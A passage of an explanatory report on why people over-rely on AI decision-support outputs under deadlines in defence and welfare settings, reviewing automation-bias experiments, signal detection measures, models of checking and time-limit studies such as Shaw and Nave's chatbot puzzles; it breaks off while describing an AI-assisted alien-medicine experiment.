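# Human overreliance on AI outputs under time pressure in defence and public decision-making

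## What overreliance on AI is and how it is measured

A person over-relies on AI when they act on a wrong output that they could have rejected. Psychologists began studying the problem in the 1990s with automated aircraft cockpits. It now concerns armed forces and public bodies, which use AI to speed up decisions that staff often have to make before they have finished checking the output.

Suppose an analyst in a military headquarters receives an assessment at 14:06. Software has compared drone images with a library of vehicles and labelled three trucks behind a farm as rocket launchers. The aircraft that could strike them must turn back at 14:10. Before accepting or rejecting the label, the analyst could watch the raw video, which would take three minutes, and telephone the unit that passed the farm that morning, which would take seven. She does neither and accepts the label, but the trucks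 are carrying grain.

The software in this invented case is an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and gives a person an assessment or recommendation to accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists military uses of such systems, including identifying friendly and enemy forces, routing units and ranking casualties for medical care. Software that scores benefit claims for possible fraud at a welfare office is also a decision-support system if an official makes the final decision.

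The analyst was under time pressure because a proper check needed ten minutes and she had four. She made a commission error, meaning she did something wrong because the system advised it. If the software had missed real launchers and she had therefore assumed the farm was clear, she would have made an omission error, a failure to act because the system gave no alert. Many errors of both kinds come from automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence.

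People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject automated advice that is correct or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

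In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that the term applies only where the person had access to evidence against the output. The bias is weak when the person never consults that evidence, and strong when the person knows of it and follows the system anyway. Where workload or lack of time left no reasonable chance to check, they would not call the error automation bias and would look for the fault in how the organisation used the system. The analyst at 14:06 had time for the video but not for the telephone call, so her case fits the weak form. It would not fit if she had had only thirty seconds, although she could still have rejected the label in that time. Overreliance is therefore easier to apply under a deadline than automation bias, because it concerns the act rather than the thinking that led to it.

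### The cockpit experiments

The usual definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who in 1996 described it as the use of automation as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). Mosier had already seen the effect in a 1992 experiment, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

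*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. The comparison matters because tired or busy people may miss things whether or not a computer is helping them. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty students each performed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who had not responded by then had missed the event.

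Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel in one corner of the screen that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid was not completely reliable but the gauges and map were always accurate. Over the eight flights, the aid failed to announce six events that needed a response and gave six other directives that the instruments contradicted. Students could catch all of these failures by looking at the right part of the screen.

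Most students either did not check or checked and followed the aid anyway. Of the six events for which the aid gave no prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 and students without it missed 0.18. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) gives these rates as 41% and 3%, citing the published paper. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but her mean implies 59%.) On the six events for which the aid gave a wrong directive, aided students made an average of 3.92 commission errors, or about 65%. One student made none, and nearly a quarter made all six.

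Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The gains on the many events where the aid was right outweighed the losses on the few where it was wrong. An organisation that looked only at total accuracy would have bought the aid, perhaps rightly, without knowing about the errors that came with it.

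The automation in this study was a simple scripted message box on a 1990s desktop computer, so the failure rates are not estimates for an AI system in a command post. The students had gauges that were never wrong, whereas the analyst at 14:06 has blurred video and a colleague's memory of the morning. Having less reliable evidence could make her less willing to overrule the software, but professional experience and high stakes could make her more careful.

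The basic effect reappears when people believe the advice comes from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters simulated the AI, so the result shows how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how well any real product performs.

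Later writers have used the term more loosely. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011, usually cited by its print year, 2012), a systematic review with a focus on healthcare, defines it as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". This definition omits Mosier and Skitka's mechanism, in which people take a mental shortcut instead of searching for information. The broad definition suits a review because many experiments record only the final decision, not whether the person checked anything. It also makes it easy to treat every wrong decision as proof of a mental shortcut, when some people will have checked and reached the wrong conclusion.

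### Which decisions to count

Every decision made with AI advice falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Here, the absence of an alert also counts as advice, because it implies that nothing needs attention. The table uses a hypothetical analyst who makes 100 decisions and receives wrong advice on 20 of them.

| | Follows the advice | Rejects the advice |
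|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong (20) | Overreliance: 8 | Appropriate reliance: 12 |
| Advice is right (80) | Appropriate reliance: 72 | Under-reliance: 8 |

An analyst's overreliance rate depends on which decisions are counted. If she makes 100 decisions with an AI system that is wrong in 20 of them, and she follows the wrong advice in 8, her rate is 8% over all decisions but 40% over the decisions where overreliance was possible. With a better system that is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, she would make 2 such errors if she still followed wrong advice 40% of the time. Her rate over all decisions would fall from 8% to 2%, although she would be no better at catching mistakes.

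A commander or minister can use the rate over all decisions to estimate how much harm to expect from a given system and its users. But this rate depends on both the quality of the system and the behaviour of the person, so it is a poor basis for comparing people, training courses or time limits. Those comparisons must use only the wrong-advice cases as the denominator. Under-reliance should likewise be measured over the right-advice cases alone. The analyst rejected right advice 8 times, as often as she followed wrong advice, but she had 80 chances to reject right advice, so her under-reliance rate was 10%.

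Agreement with the system is even weaker evidence. The analyst followed the advice in 80 of 100 decisions, which matched the system's 80% accuracy, but she still made 16 errors.

Published rates of overreliance can vary widely with the denominator. For her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 invented patients each, first alone and then with computer advice that was wrong 30% of the time. She had also planned to test time pressure, but too few doctors responded. The doctors switched from a correct prescription to an incorrect one in 5.2% of all 520 cases, or about 27. Only 156 cases carried wrong advice, so if all the harmful switches happened there, the rate was about 17%. The doctors' first answers were correct only about half the time. If that was also true of the wrong-advice cases,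 the rate among those that began with a correct prescription would be about a third. The advice also improved the decision in 13.1% of all cases, so on balance it helped the doctors.

### Why studies ask for a first answer

Goddard could make these distinctions because she recorded what each doctor thought before the advice appeared. Without that record, researchers can't tell whether a person who follows wrong advice was misled by it or would have made the same mistake alone.

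Blaming the computer for every error that matches its faulty output can greatly overstate overreliance, because people make many of the same errors without it. In the same thesis, Goddard pooled four earlier experiments, three on reading electrocardiograms and one on drug orders, in which some clinicians worked with faulty computer output and others did the same task without it. With the computer, 231 of 427 decisions (54%) were wrong in the way the output suggested, compared with 172 of 407 (42%) without it. She estimated that the faulty output increased the risk of such errors by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Most of the errors made with the computer would therefore probably have occurred anyway.

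Experiments with a control group that receives no advice, such as those four and the 1999 cockpit study, measure the average effect of advice. To measure its effect on each person in each case, researchers can record participants' answers before showing them the advice and then let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a two-step or multi-step procedure of this kind. Kahn and colleagues also used one with cadets at the West Point military academy.

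Even when a study records people's answers before they receive advice, researchers disagree about what to count as overreliance. They differ over cases where a person's first answer is wrong, the advice is wrong and the final answer is wrong. On the traditional view, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of the studies, this is overreliance because the person accepted wrong advice. Ten studies applied a newer view, which excludes such cases because the advice changed nothing. The newer view uses two measures. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with a right answer keep it after receiving wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch after receiving right advice. The newer view is better for measuring the influence of advice, but the traditional count is still useful to an organisation that relies on its staff to catch the system's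 mistakes, because a mistake made by both the person and the system still gets through.

The two-step procedure has a drawback for studying hurried decisions, because it makes people look at the case before they see any advice. The analyst at 14:06 saw the label first, and it shaped whatever she thought afterwards. Experiments of this type may therefore understate overreliance in jobs where the output arrives before the evidence. Another reason for caution is that 20 of the 22 studies used novices rather than people with experience of the task or of AI.

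### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A person can reduce overreliance in two ways. She can get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or she can simply reject more of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. It needs two shares:

- H is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects.
- F is the share of right outputs that the person rejects.

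From these come sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", and the response criterion, written c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, which peaks at 0 and is measured in standard deviations. The value z(H) is the point with a share H of the curve's area to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of the peak, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the peak, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The conversion stretches differences near the ends of the scale. Going from 89% to 99% counts for about four times as much as going from 50% to 60%, which reflects how much harder it is to remove the last few errors.

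The formulas are based on a model in which each output gives the person some impression of wrongness, and she rejects the output when that impression passes a threshold. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that she rejects wrong and right outputs equally often and so cannot tell them apart. The criterion (c) is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means she is reluctant to reject outputs, and a negative c means she rejects them readily.

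Suppose that the invented analyst hears a general warning that the software makes mistakes, and then makes another 100 decisions.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (H) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Right outputs rejected (F) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| Errors of both kinds | 16 | 24 |

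Her overreliance has halved, from 40% of the wrong outputs to 20%, but her sensitivity has not changed. She has become more suspicious of all outputs, right and wrong, and now makes more errors in total. A study that measured only overreliance would report a success. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If following a wrong label kills the people in the trucks, while rejecting a right one lets a launcher drive away, four fewer errors of the first kind may well be worth twelve more of the second. But any claim that training makes people better at spotting bad outputs requires a rise in d′, and a change in c is not enough.

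These measures require many cases. Each student in the 1999 study faced six wrong directives, and a student who rejected all six would have an H of 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers avoid this with small numerical corrections or by pooling participants, but either method makes the estimate for any one person rough. The meaning of "sensitivity" also varies between fields. In medicine, and in Goddard's thesis, it means the share of true cases that a test or reader detects, which is closer to H alone than to d′.

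### Trust and reliance

Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, which is far easier to measure because researchers can simply ask people about it. Of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 20 included some measure of opinion or feeling alongside the behavioural ones, but they conclude that trust is a poor guide to whether reliance is appropriate. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, which reveals little about what she does when it is wrong. Someone else may distrust it but follow it anyway because he has forty more files to clear by evening and writing an objection takes time.

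Students with the monitoring aid underestimated its accuracy but still followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives. On average, they guessed that its directives were correct 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Attitudes were still relevant, since Skitka found more errors of both kinds among students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility. But that question concerns how people divided the work with the machine, which a general trust rating can miss.

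Trained pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and action. Aviation Today reported that, during simulated flights, a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

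## Why a deadline reduces checking

Checking an AI system's output takes time that a person could spend on other work, so even careful people leave some outputs unchecked. A check is worth making when

p × q × L > C

- p is the chance that the output is wrong.
- q is the chance that a check finds the error, if there is one.
- L is the loss from acting on the wrong output.
- C is the cost of the check.

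The left-hand side is the average loss that the check prevents. L and C must be in the same unit. Minutes of staff time work well enough for clerical errors, but nobody can sensibly convert the deaths of people in a wrongly labelled truck into minutes.

Suppose that 5% of the fraud scores reaching a welfare office are wrong, and that a full check takes 12 minutes and finds 80% of errors. Each check then catches 0.04 errors on average (0.05 × 0.8). If a wrong decision leads to ten hours of appeals and corrections, a check saves 24 minutes on average, twice the time it takes. If a wrong decision leads to only one hour of extra work, a check saves 2.4 minutes and the official should move on to the next file. A check saves more time than it takes only when a wrong decision would create more than 300 minutes of work.

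A deadline raises C by adding whatever the person loses by finishing late to the time the check takes. The analyst with the rocket-launcher label had four minutes. Looking at the video would have taken three, so she would have lost little by doing it unless other work was waiting. The telephone call would have taken seven, and she would have missed the strike, a serious loss if the trucks really were launchers. That loss could justify skipping the call, but not the video.

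A deadline can also lower q, because a person who stops early finds fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where e is about 2.718 and κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 7.5 minutes, a 12-minute check finds 80% of errors and a 2.4-minute check finds 27%. A checker finds errors fastest in the first minutes, so on this model a hurried check is much better than none.

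### How correct outputs lower the estimate of p

Users rarely know p and have to estimate it from experience. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) analysed the estimates of 240 students who classified ships with an automated aid. After each classification, the students saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the aid would be correct next time. Their estimates lagged behind changes in the aid's true reliability and depended heavily on its most recent results. The model that generally fitted best was a version of the delta rule, in which people move their estimate part of the way towards the latest outcome. The students differed widely, and some seemed not to learn at all.

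Suppose an official starts with the true error rate of 5% and moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. After ten correct outputs in a row, she puts the error rate at 1.7%. If each error loses ten hours, she now expects a full check to save about 8 minutes instead of 24, so it no longer seems worth the 12 minutes it takes. But the true error rate is still 5%, and at that rate a run of ten correct outputs will occur 60% of the time.

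Ten outputs are far too few to justify that conclusion. In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix if caught and ten hours if missed. Checking takes more time than it saves once the error rate falls below 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the user would need to check 352 outputs and find no errors.

A single mistake would push the official's estimate back up to nearly 12%, but only if she saw it. The students always learned the right answer, whereas an official who accepts a wrong fraud score may never find out that it was wrong. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 users who learned the truth about an AI system only when they verified its answers. Accepting an answer unchecked left them with too favourable an impression of the system. When users could also see their peers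 accepting answers unchecked, a score for overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Biswas built both effects into the simulation, so it shows how checking could collapse in a group, but not how often this happens in real offices.

Being busy may make the problem worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Strickland and colleagues suggest that operators under a high workload may stop tracking a system's performance and rely on their earlier estimate of it. They could not test this because the students had only one task.

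### When skipping a check is reasonable

A person can reasonably skip a check when the time and effort it takes outweigh the harm it is likely to prevent. She will sometimes accept a wrong output as a result. This still counts as overreliance, so some overreliance is not proof of poor judgement. She is at fault when she skips a check that was worth the time and effort, given what she knew or could easily have found out.

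The official's estimate of L, the loss from a wrong decision, may also differ from her employer's. Suppose a wrong decision takes up 600 minutes of the welfare office's time but only 100 of hers, because another team handles appeals. A full check takes her 12 minutes and saves her an average of 4, but it saves the office 24. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that workers in this position can rationally check too little, even without psychological bias. In its model, a slight difference in a worker's ability to find errors can also shift her abruptly from checking to not checking. Warning such workers about automation bias would not remove their reason for skipping checks.

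A person who has no time to check an output can still reject it, so lack of time alone doesn't justify accepting it. If striking the wrong trucks is ten times as bad as letting real launchers escape, the analyst should accept an unchecked label only when its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

When the error rate is uncertain, overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, with an average of five minutes to find an error, a user who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per task at first but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A user who thinks it is ten times its true value loses only 7 minutes. These figures assume that the user has no time limit for checking and that the true error rate is well above the minimum at which checking is worthwhile.

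### Decisions made in seconds

In very quick decisions, people look at the evidence until they have seen enough, and they may never choose whether to check. When they are hurried, they decide on less evidence. Psychologists represent this with evidence-accumulation models. In the type used in most work on automated advice, each possible answer has a running total of evidence, and the person chooses the first answer whose total reaches a threshold. The totals start at slightly different points and grow at different speeds from one decision to the next, which explains why people are inconsistent and make mistakes.

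A deadline lowers the threshold in these models. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) explains that waiting for more evidence lets random fluctuations average out, so decisions made on less evidence are faster but less accurate. Advice can be represented as a head start for the recommended answer. The table uses invented numbers, without random variation, to show how a lower threshold and a head start could combine when the advice is wrong.

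| | Threshold of 100 | Threshold of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer: starts at 0, gains 10 a second | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Wrong, recommended answer: starts at 20, gains 6 a second | 13.3 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

With the high threshold, the correct answer reaches the threshold first and the person overrules the advice, but with the low threshold the wrong answer reaches it first and the person follows the advice. The advice gives the wrong answer the same head start in both cases, but that head start is a fifth of the evidence needed to reach the high threshold and half of the evidence needed to reach the low one.

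Advice could instead work by slowing the growth of evidence for the opposite answer. Suppose it cuts the correct answer's gain from 10 a second to 7 and gives the wrong answer no head start. The correct answer then reaches the high threshold in 14.3 seconds and the low one in 5.7, before the wrong answer does in 16.7 and 6.7. So a deadline need not give advice more influence, although slower answers are a problem when time is short.

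In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues tested these possibilities with 24 people in a simplified air traffic control task. Each person made 2,400 decisions, with eight seconds each time to judge whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. For half the decisions, they had an aid that was right 90% of the time. They were 89% accurate without the aid, 94% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. Overall, the aid raised their accuracy to about 92%.

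Correct answers took about two seconds when the advice was right, about the same as without the aid, whereas a head start towards the advised answer should have made them faster. When people correctly overruled wrong advice, they took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 for matching decisions without the aid. In the fitted model, most of the aid's effect came from slower growth of evidence for the answer opposite to the advice. A version that included a head start gained no support, and the amount of evidence people needed before answering hardly changed. But the experimenters penalised accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as rejecting right advice, which gave participants a strong reason to keep looking at the aircraft.

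People may use a more reliable aid differently. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in the same kind of task. People mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser. With the more reliable aid, they also counted the recommendation itself as evidence for the answer, and people who trusted the aid more tended to do this more. Counting the recommendation as evidence is riskier than slowing the opposite answer, because a strong enough recommendation could trigger a decision before the person has taken in much of the display.

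Attributing advice to AI can also make people more cautious. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to accept or reject advice about broken bones in X-rays, and prompted them to answer quickly. In the first experiment, participants took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice was attributed to AI rather than to other people, and the fitted model had a higher decision threshold for AI advice. Participants were about equally likely to agree with either. The threshold was still higher for AI advice in a second experiment, when the human advice was attributed to expert radiologists.

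Neither the X-ray experiments nor the 24-person air traffic study compared a short time limit with a longer one, and most people in the air traffic study answered well within the eight-second limit. The fitted models therefore show how people combine advice with evidence, but how a deadline changes this is still a prediction. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment on pathology images with and without time pressure. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reliance on AI advice was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it.

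### A queue with too little time

When outputs arrive in a queue, time spent checking one cannot be spent on the others. Suppose the welfare official receives 200 outputs in a 480-minute shift and does nothing but check them. Ten are wrong, and a full check still takes 12 minutes and finds 80% of errors. She has time for only 40 full checks. If she picks the 40 outputs at random, on average they will include two of the wrong ones and she will catch 1.6.

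She could instead spend 2.4 minutes on every output. If these brief checks find 30% of errors, she will catch 3. Brief checks do better here because each takes a fifth as long as a full check but finds more than a fifth as many errors. If they found less than 16% of errors, perhaps because most errors can only be found by making a telephone call, she would catch more with 40 full checks.

A warning flag could also direct a reviewer to the riskiest outputs. If it marks 40 of 200 outputs, and those 40 contain five of the ten errors, full checks of the 40 will catch four errors. She will miss the five errors in the other 160 outputs because she never checks them.

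The office then doubles the number of outputs without adding staff. The error rate stays at 5%, and the flag now marks 80 outputs, which again contain half the errors.

| Use of the 480 minutes | 200 outputs, 10 wrong | 400 outputs, 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 full checks at random | 1.6 caught, 8.4 missed | 1.6 caught, 18.4 missed |
| 200 brief checks | 3 caught, 7 missed | 3 caught, 17 missed |
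| 40 full checks of flagged outputs | 4 caught, 6 missed | 4 caught, 16 missed |

Whichever method she uses, she catches no more errors than before, so all ten additional errors get through. If each error wastes ten hours, a full check of any of these outputs would be worth the 12 minutes it takes, but she doesn't have time to fully check most of them, and whoever set the size of the queue is at fault for that.

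### Whether faster systems free time for checking

However, a faster system could give people more time to check. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that "in a perfect world" AI takes over technical detail and lets military users spend more time on larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war. This is plausible because an analyst who no longer has to search hours of drone video has more time to examine the few minutes that matter.

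An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that there is little reason to have a human reviewer unless she independently repeats the AI system's work, but that doing so removes much of the reason for using AI. This is a problem when a check takes as long as the original task, but many checks are quicker. For example, confirming that three trucks are parked behind a particular farm takes far less time than finding them.

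Even quick checks use up much of the time saved. OpenAI said in 2025 that AI models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than human experts. Lijo points out that, according to OpenAI's paper, GPT-5 makes the work 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. Even if GPT-5 made no mistakes, review would limit the gain to 3.6 times. A manager who plans staffing around the 100-times figure will leave no time for review.

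Managers may also use the saved time to produce more outputs. If the office in the example doubles both its queue, to 400, and its checking time, random full checks will still catch 16% of the errors, but the number missed will rise from 8.4 to 16.8. To keep missed errors at 8.4, staff would have to make 290 full checks, which would take 3,480 minutes, or more than seven shifts. Halving the system's error rate would halve the number of errors missed with the same checks.

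Faster AI therefore improves checking only if the organisation reserves the time saved for checking and limits the number of outputs, or makes each check quicker or more effective. If the software had labelled the trucks at 13:55 instead of 14:06, the analyst would have had 15 minutes before the aircraft turned back, enough to check the video and make the telephone call. She would lose that advantage if her commander brought the strike forward or gave her four more labels to approve in the same 15 minutes.

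## What experiments with time limits have found

Researchers can test the effect of a deadline by giving some people less time than others while controlling when the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in one of the three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Their pooled analysis covers 1,372 people and 9,593 answers.

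Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. About half of its answers were wrong.

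Study 1 had no time limit. Of 359 people in a university laboratory, 121 worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The other 238 had the chatbot and got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone.

People opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, and when they did, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 42% of those puzzles. Many would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm. People lost nearly a third of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

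### The 30-second limit

In Study 2, all 485 participants could use the chatbot for six puzzles and worked alone on one, which came at a random point. Shaw and Nave gave 228 of them 30 seconds per puzzle, including any time spent consulting the chatbot, and gave the other 257 as long as they liked. The researchers expected the limit to increase reliance on the chatbot.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
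|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed correct advice, once opened | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice, once opened | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct when working alone | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

A time limit can make people answer less accurately, use the AI more, or accept more of its mistakes. These are separate effects, and in Study 2 only accuracy clearly changed. It fell by about 14 percentage points when people worked alone and by 13 when they had the chatbot. People opened the chatbot slightly less often under the limit, and those who opened it followed wrong advice about as often with or without the limit.

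Participants were also poor at telling wrong advice from right advice, with or without the time limit. Without it, they rejected 25% of the wrong advice and 20% of the right advice. With it, they rejected 28% of the wrong advice and 33% of the right advice. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two (0 is chance), was about 0.2 without the limit and slightly below 0 with it. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

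Oddly, hurried people followed correct advice less often. Shaw and Nave scored unanswered puzzles as incorrect, so one possible reason is that some people opened the chatbot and then ran out of time. People may also not have used the chatbot more because they had to ask it a question and read the reply within the same 30 seconds. The analyst at 14:06 didn't need that extra time, because the label was already on her screen.

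### Whether the limit tripled the odds of following wrong advice

The same paper also contains a figure that seems to show the opposite. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with little scrutiny. They report that time pressure multiplied the odds of it by 3.19 in the pooled data from all three studies. A reader could easily conclude that hurried people were three times as likely to follow a wrong answer.

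Shaw and Nave's odds ratio of 3.19 covers only cases in which someone opened the chatbot for a puzzle and it was wrong. Overall, people followed the wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases, rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in 7.1%. The ratio compares following the advice with rejecting it and answering correctly, so it leaves out the last 7.1% of cases.

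The table shows how the three outcomes changed. The values in the left-hand column are approximate because they are calculated backwards from the changes that Shaw and Nave report.

| What people did with wrong advice | No limit and no bonus | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | about 18% | 6.2% |
| Rejected it and answered wrongly | about 6% | 13.8% |

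Without the time limit, people followed wrong advice about 4 times as often as they correctly overruled it, and with the limit, about 13 times as often. This threefold increase arose almost entirely because correct overruling became rare. The share of people who followed the advice rose by only about 4 percentage points. If all rejections of the advice are counted, including those where the final answer was still wrong, the odds of following it rose by only about a quarter. The threefold figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

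The 80% in this table differs from the 72.3% that Shaw and Nave report for Study 2, even though Study 2 was the only one with a time limit. Their main text does not explain the difference. By either figure, the time limit did not greatly increase overreliance. It made people much less likely to work out the right answer after the AI gave them a wrong one. Part of that effect is a loss of accuracy that also occurred without any AI.

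The reported rates of following wrong advice, 73% pooled across all three studies and 80% in Study 1, count only cases in which the person chose to open the chatbot. They do not measure the share of participants who over-relied or the share of all wrong outputs that people accepted. If people in Study 2 opened the chatbot equally often whether it was right or wrong, they followed about 40% of all wrong outputs without the time limit and 36% with it.

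### When a poor adviser is still worth consulting

Hurried people may still gain from an AI system that is often wrong, because they make many mistakes without it. In Study 2, Shaw and Nave compared 170 people who opened the chatbot once or never with 315 who opened it more often. The accuracy of those who rarely used it fell from 51.5% without a time limit to 34.0% with one. Frequent users' accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong.

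These figures suggest that, without the time limit, a chatbot must be right about 52% of the time for its users to do as well as people who ignore it. With the limit, it must be right about 37% of the time. A chatbot that was right half the time was therefore some help to people in a hurry but no help to people with plenty of time.

The estimate is rough because participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Frequent users might also behave differently if the chatbot were wrong more often. Still, if employers get staff to rely less on AI under a deadline, what the staff do instead may be worse.

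### A bonus and immediate feedback

In Study 3, which had no time limit, Shaw and Nave told 238 of the 450 online participants after each puzzle whether their answer was correct, and offered them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

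The bonus and feedback made people better at telling wrong advice from right advice, not just more suspicious. On these pooled shares, d′, which measures that ability, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. The same group received both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

People still followed more than half of the wrong advice, and the chatbot's mistakes continued to lower accuracy. When it was set to be wrong, people with the bonus and feedback got 45.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 64.2% when they worked alone. In the control group, the figures were 30.7% and 42.4%. The bonus and feedback raised accuracy in every condition but did not narrow the gap between working alone and having a chatbot that was wrong. Study 3 does not show whether they would help people who had only 30 seconds.

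### Whether the advice or the person's own answer comes first

A deadline did increase overreliance in an experiment where the AI's recommendation was on the screen from the start. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to play doctors treating sick aliens. Participants used a set of logical rules to choose a medicine based on each alien's symptoms. One medicine was best, another was correct but inferior, and the rest were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers gave half credit for the inferior medicine, so the AI scored 70%.

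Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. A third group received a random mix of these two arrangements and puzzles with no AI, and a control group never had the AI.

Two timers created the time pressure. One counted down to the end of the session, and the other showed a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red when that time ran out. People could keep working after that, so the limit was less strict than the one in Study 2.

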